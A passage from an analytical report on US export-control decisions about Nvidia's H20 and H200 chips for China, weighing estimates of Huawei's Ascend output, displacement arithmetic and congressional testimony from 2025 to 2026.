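The first rule is close to Lutnick's aim of staying one step ahead of what China can build, and it might have allowed the H20. The H20 is usually listed with a TPP of 2,368 and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. TechNode's figures for the 910C give a TPP of 12,800 (800 × 16) and a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. The H20's TPP is therefore far below the 910C's, but its bandwidth is 25% higher. BIS would have had to decide whether 25% is marginal, and whether the 910C counts as a chip that China makes when its dies are Taiwanese and its memory is Korean.

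The real disagreement was over the cap, which depends on knowing how many chips China makes. McGuire calculates that 800,000 910Cs would equal about 5% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2025, so 200,000 would equal about 1.25%. If Nvidia's output stands in for America's total, the cap would leave room for imports worth 5% of that total if China makes 800,000 chips, and 8.75% if it makes 200,000. By relying on Kessler's low estimate, which he repeated in August, Moolenaar would have let in 75% more American computing power than his rule was meant to allow.

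Rhodium Group also objected that if the limit moves with Chinese technology, the US has to sell China better chips each time China improves its own.

### Would H20s displace Ascend chips or add to them?

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues projected 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The calculation assumes that the other 152,000 were 910Bs, each with roughly half of a 910C's memory bandwidth. It compares this output with one million H20s, about a year's sales before the licence requirement, as follows.

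Computing power, in quintillions of operations per second:

- H20s: 1,000,000 × 148 trillion = 148
- Huawei: 653,000 × 800 trillion + 152,000 × 320 trillion = 571

Memory bandwidth, in millions of terabytes per second:

- H20s: 1,000,000 × 4 = 4.0
- Huawei: 653,000 × 3.2 + 152,000 × 1.6 = 2.3

The H20s would have equalled only 26% of Huawei's computing power for the year but 171% of its memory bandwidth. Sacks's description of an outdated chip is fair for the training of large models, which needs a great deal of arithmetic. Moolenaar was right about inference. The balance changes with Huawei's output:

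| Huawei's yearly output | One million H20s as a share of its computing power | One million H20s as a share of its memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips, all 910Cs (Kessler's limit) | 93% | 625% |
| 805,000 chips (Patel and colleagues) | 26% | 171% |
| 2,000,000 chips, all 910Cs (hypothetical) | 9% | 63% |

Based on Kessler's estimate, even simple arithmetic makes the sales appear to nearly double Huawei's contribution. With two million 910Cs, H20s would add little for training but would still matter for inference.

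Whether they would add anything at all depends on how much of the demand Chinese chipmakers can meet. Of the 4 million or so AI cards that buyers in China took in 2025, Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, or 41%, according to Khaleej Times. Suppose that demand stays at 4 million and that the only American chips on offer are one million H20s. An H20 then displaces a Chinese chip only once Chinese companies can supply more than the remaining 3 million:

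- At 41% of demand, buyers are 2.35 million chips short, so all one million H20s are additions.
- At 75%, they are exactly one million short, and the H20s still displace nothing.
- At 90%, they are 400,000 short, so 400,000 H20s are additions and 600,000 displace Chinese chips.
- At 100%, every H20 displaces a Chinese chip.

If other Chinese chipmakers kept their output at the 2025 level, Huawei would have to make about 2.2 million chips a year, some 2.7 times its 2025 shipments, before H20s displaced any Chinese chips. So on the 2025 figures the opponents were right, and their conclusion would have held with a figure of 800,000 chips instead of 200,000. The advocates' case becomes strong when Chinese chipmakers can nearly meet domestic demand. If a million H20s replaced a million 910Cs, China would lose more than four fifths of those chips' computing power but get a quarter more memory bandwidth.

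The calculation treats all cards as equal and demand as fixed. Some buyers would surely have cancelled an Ascend order to get an H20, but while chips were short, another company would have bought the Ascend. Actual demand was probably above 4 million cards, since buyers managed to get that many under export controls. The higher the demand, the more H20 sales would have added to Ascend sales rather than replaced them.

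The advocates' longer-term argument was that losing sales to Nvidia would leave Huawei with less money to expand. A single year's figures can't settle that, but in 2025 Huawei was limited by memory rather than money. Patel and colleagues expected it to have enough dies for almost 1.5 million chips but enough memory for only 805,000, and US controls had cut off the main foreign supply of that memory. They also report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before, even though Nvidia was selling H20s freely. Huawei might have spent more without that competition. Patel and colleagues concluded that American chips would give China a buffer until its own production caught up.

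### The H20 as a bargaining chip

The administration also defended the July decision as part of a trade deal. Lutnick said the renewed sales were linked to an agreement on rare-earth magnets (Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025)), which American manufacturers needed from China. Bessent said of the H20 controls that "you might say that that was a negotiating chip" in the talks in Geneva and London.

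Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the China and Foreign Affairs committees, wrote to Lutnick on 27 July that these statements contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony. According to their letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), Meeks had asked Kessler on 12 June whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler denied it and said that BIS imposed controls "based on an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". The two Democrats argued that the administration had misled the public either in April, when it called the H20 a security risk, or in July, when Bessent said Huawei had an equivalent.

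The Commerce Department's public response was to a similar letter from five Democratic senators. According to Combs, in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*, a spokesperson said that the Biden administration had let H20s flow freely into China and that Trump's was the first to require a licence. The spokesperson added that the department would carefully weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each application. The point about who restricted the H20 is fair, but it doesn't explain the conflicting statements.

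Kessler's testimony about why BIS imposes controls and Lutnick's explanation for lifting one could both be true if BIS restricted the H20 for security reasons in April and the White House later traded the restriction away. But the government sent Nvidia its letter on the same day that it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, and Rhodium Group took the July remarks to mean that officials had intended the ban as a bargaining chip all along. On the other hand, the Institute for Progress cited earlier reports that rules covering the H20 might already be ready, which suggests that BIS wanted the restriction before the tariff fight escalated.

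The charge of false testimony is therefore unproven. Bessent is harder to defend because, as Rhodium Group notes, he told the Senate after the London talks that there would be "no quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths. Hassett said the decision followed "very, very careful scrutiny", but the Democrats cited a New York Times report that Trump had decided by the end of his hour-long meeting with Huang.

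## The H200 decision and the revised view of Huawei, December 2025 to December 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The H200 is a standard product that Nvidia also sells in the US. It matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and it has faster memory than both. Nvidia still could not sell chips from its newer generation, Blackwell, to China.

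A day later, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) described the reasoning, based on the account of one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. According to this person, Trump concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it every model to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei.

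The same person said officials had judged that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one machine, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. The person said officials also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Six months earlier, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips of any kind in a year.

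### CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72

The first finding is right based on the chips' specifications. The table uses TechNode's figures for the 910C, Nvidia's usual ratings for the Blackwell chip in an NVL72, and SemiAnalysis's estimates of electricity use.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit operations per second, one chip | 800 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 0.32 times |
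| 16-bit operations per second, whole system | 307 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion | 1.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth, whole system | 1,229 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second | 2.1 times |
| Electricity | about 560 kilowatts | about 145 kilowatts | 3.9 times |

Huawei's chip has a third of the speed, so its system uses more than five times as many. The system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. These are peak speeds, and 384 chips that must constantly exchange data will fall further short of their peak than 72 will, unless Huawei's networking is very good. Bloomberg's source didn't say which tasks the officials had compared.

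The comparison also fits the decision poorly, because Trump released the H200, not the NVL72. About 310 H200s would match the raw computing power of a CloudMatrix 384. Whether selling them gives China anything new depends on how many CloudMatrix systems Chinese companies can get, so the argument rests on the second finding.

### "A few million" chips

Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compares the officials' estimate with Huawei's much smaller reported plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That many chips would fill about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems.

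Even if "a few million" meant only two million, Huawei would have needed 4 million dies to make that many 910Cs, at two dies each, but it reportedly planned for at most 1.6 million across the whole Ascend line. It would also have needed 16 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million before US controls cut off their supply. The source may have confused chips with dies, or officials may have known of supplies that outside analysts didn't. The estimate as reported was at least ten times Kessler's, and the reporting doesn't explain the increase.

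According to the earlier calculation for the H20, imports start to displace Chinese chips only once Huawei makes about 2.2 million a year. The advocates of sales therefore have a good case if Huawei makes three million chips a year and a poor one if it makes 600,000.

### Moolenaar's reply

Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Lutnick on 12 December. He accepted that CloudMatrix 384 beats the NVL72 as a single system, but objected that this comparison ignores aggregate compute, the total computing power of all a country's chips. He quoted SemiAnalysis's remark that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints". In other words, China can easily supply the extra electricity, but it is short of chips, and CloudMatrix 384 needs five times as many as the NVL72.

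This is his strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on Kessler's low estimate, which he left out this time. Its weakness is that developers train a model on one cluster, not on all of the country's chips. If Beijing steers scarce chips to one or two favoured companies, those companies could build very large clusters even while the country as a whole falls behind.

He also argued that the 910C was barely a Chinese chip. He cited the Taiwanese and Korean parts that TechInsights had found in it, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale by itself, "or even at all". Those parts are solid evidence about past production but weaker evidence about future production, because Huawei had reason to replace them and was already trying to. He further claimed that Huawei's planned 910D was a step backward and so a tacit admission of failure, but he cited only an article on an investment website.

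Moolenaar called the H200 "generations beyond" China's domestic capabilities. The H200 is about 24% faster at arithmetic than Huawei's 910C and has 50% more memory bandwidth, a clear lead but not one of several generations. His claim is defensible only if the 910C doesn't count as a domestic chip. He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision.

### The January 2026 rule

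That was the day on which BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. BIS had previously handled applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case if they meet several conditions:

- **Performance:** The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about 15,800 and 4,800.
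- **Volume:** The total TPP of a model's exports to China and Macau is no more than half of what the company has shipped to US customers since the model's launch.
- **American supply:** The exports don't delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users.
- **Users:** The buyer isn't military, screens its own customers, and discloses which Chinese companies will use the chips remotely.
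- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the US checks a sample from every shipment.

Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the US for testing, which lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. Licence applications to supply Chinese companies' data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial.

The BIS volume cap is based on Nvidia's US sales, whereas the cap Moolenaar proposed in August 2025 would have been based on China's total computing power. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the US, it may sell up to 500,000 in China. BIS can therefore apply the cap without estimating Huawei's production.

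BIS doesn't mention Huawei in the rule or give a figure for Chinese supply. The closest it comes to either is a line about ensuring that the destination country's computing capabilities don't exceed America's. BIS also restates an older clause that allows case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, but it doesn't say that an Ascend chip is such a product. In the accompanying press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler justified the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If the view of Huawei that Bloomberg reported drove the decision, BIS left it out of the formal justification, where critics could have tested it.

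Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended the rule before the House Science Committee on 14 January. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, he called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressed the volume cap and the ban on using H200s in Chinese data centres overseas. When Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised nuclear weapons design and military logistics, Kratsios answered that "the Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these." His answer again concerned the quality of China's chips. It is somewhat persuasive for military uses, which may need only a few thousand chips, but it doesn't address how many more models Chinese companies could train and run with several hundred thousand H200s.

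At a Foreign Affairs hearing the same day, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Meeks again accused the administration of using export controls as a bargaining chip.

### H200 shipments in 2026

Sacks had doubts within four days of Trump's announcement. On 12 December he cited news reports and said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country.

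Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee on 22 April that China had bought no H200s. He said he understood that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, but that the central government "has not let them, as of yet", because it was trying to keep investment focused on domestic industry (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*, 2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" (The Standard, 2026).

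Beijing then relented slightly. ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending import approval.

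On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

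The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price was about 250,000 yuan, or roughly $35,000, per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion in sales would be about 70,000 chips, and 600,000 would have cost about $21 billion. If Kessler was right in July, Nvidia can't have sold many of them before the quarter began late that month either. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people, and it may be too high or include chips that nobody has yet paid for. A total of about 70,000 fits much better with deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies.

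### Displacement after the H200 decision

The administration had hoped that selling H200s in China would take sales from Huawei and discourage investment in Chinese chipmakers. This depended on Chinese companies being free to choose the chips, but Beijing made the decision for them. Lutnick said in April that it had kept the H200s out to protect investment in Chinese chipmakers.

Beijing's later terms for letting some chips in also made them less likely to displace Huawei's. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted those companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and increasingly run the finished models on domestic ones. Under this policy, companies use the American imports for training, the task for which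 Huawei's chips are least suited, and Huawei keeps the rest of the market.

Prices also suggest that H200s and Huawei's chips were both scarce. If so, imports mostly add to China's computing power. H200 servers tripled in price in a year. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT, a new inference chip, by 60%, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

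Advocates of sales can point to Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market. 凤凰网's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20.3% to 28%. The article doesn't name the research firm, though the 2025 shares match IDC's shipment counts. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)). Perhaps Beijing could refuse the H200 only because years of controls had already given Huawei customers and experience. But the drop in 2026 came while Washington was allowing sales and Beijing was blocking them, so it is poor evidence that looser American rules would have preserved Nvidia's share.

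Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing allows the imports, they will test the displacement argument on a far larger scale than the H200 has.

### Huawei's output and chips in 2026

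Huawei's main new product in 2026 was the Ascend 950 series. The first version, the 950PR, went on sale around March, and the 950DT has faster and larger memory. These are Huawei's first AI chips with memory it designed itself, which partly answers Moolenaar's point about Korean parts. However, Huawei has said little about how much of that memory it can make. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

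In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls, said that the 950PR still lagged behind the H100 of 2022. He put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, a gap that could grow to 17 times by 2027. He also cited estimates by the Institute for Progress for 2026 production, measured in equivalents of the B300, a Blackwell chip: 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei and 6.89 million for the US. Feith summarised this as "about 1%-2%", and the division bears him out:

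- 62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 0.9%
- 160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 2.3%

Moolenaar (2026) made a similar comparison in April in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. He said the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei had announced it would produce equaled less than a week of American output, adjusted for quality. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a week of American output is about 132,000 B300s. At five to eight 950PRs per B300, Huawei's 750,000 chips equal 94,000 to 150,000 B300s, so about a week is a fair estimate.

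The estimates for Huawei may be too low, however. A 910C has about 0.32 of a B300's speed on 16-bit numbers, so even the upper figure of 160,000 is equivalent to only 500,000 910Cs, fewer than Huawei reportedly planned to make. If Huawei met that plan and also made all 750,000 950PRs, at the favourable rate of five per B300, the total would be:

600,000 × 0.32 + 750,000 ÷ 5 = 342,000 B300 equivalents

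That is 5% of American production, more than twice the top of Feith's range. Two million 910Cs, the low end of what officials reportedly expected, would come to 640,000, or about 9%. Moolenaar's argument about aggregate compute therefore holds even under the administration's high estimate. There is also no sign that Huawei came near that estimate. The two plans add up to 1.35 million chips. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand when it presented its next generation, the Ascend 960, in September.

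By the same conversion, 600,000 H200s equal about 240,000 B300s. If the reported stock in Hong Kong is real and Beijing allows it into the mainland, those chips alone would give China the equivalent of about 70% of the generous estimate of Huawei's output for the year.

Huawei also makes only some of the chips that Chinese companies use. Feith cited a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. Other Chinese companies rent American chips in third countries, a practice BIS moved to restrict in November 2026 (CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026)). The more BIS restricts renting, the more any H200s it licenses will matter.

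Huawei is seeking customers abroad even though its chips are scarce in China. It set 30 November as the date for offering its Ascend 950 cloud service outside China, two months after the domestic launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). This supports the advocates' warning about foreign markets more directly than the eight chips in Malaysia did, although any chips that Huawei reserves for foreign customers will be unavailable to Chinese companies.

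Huang, by then back as chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. His prepared remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), argued that the US is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" and did not mention Huawei. Under questioning, he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.
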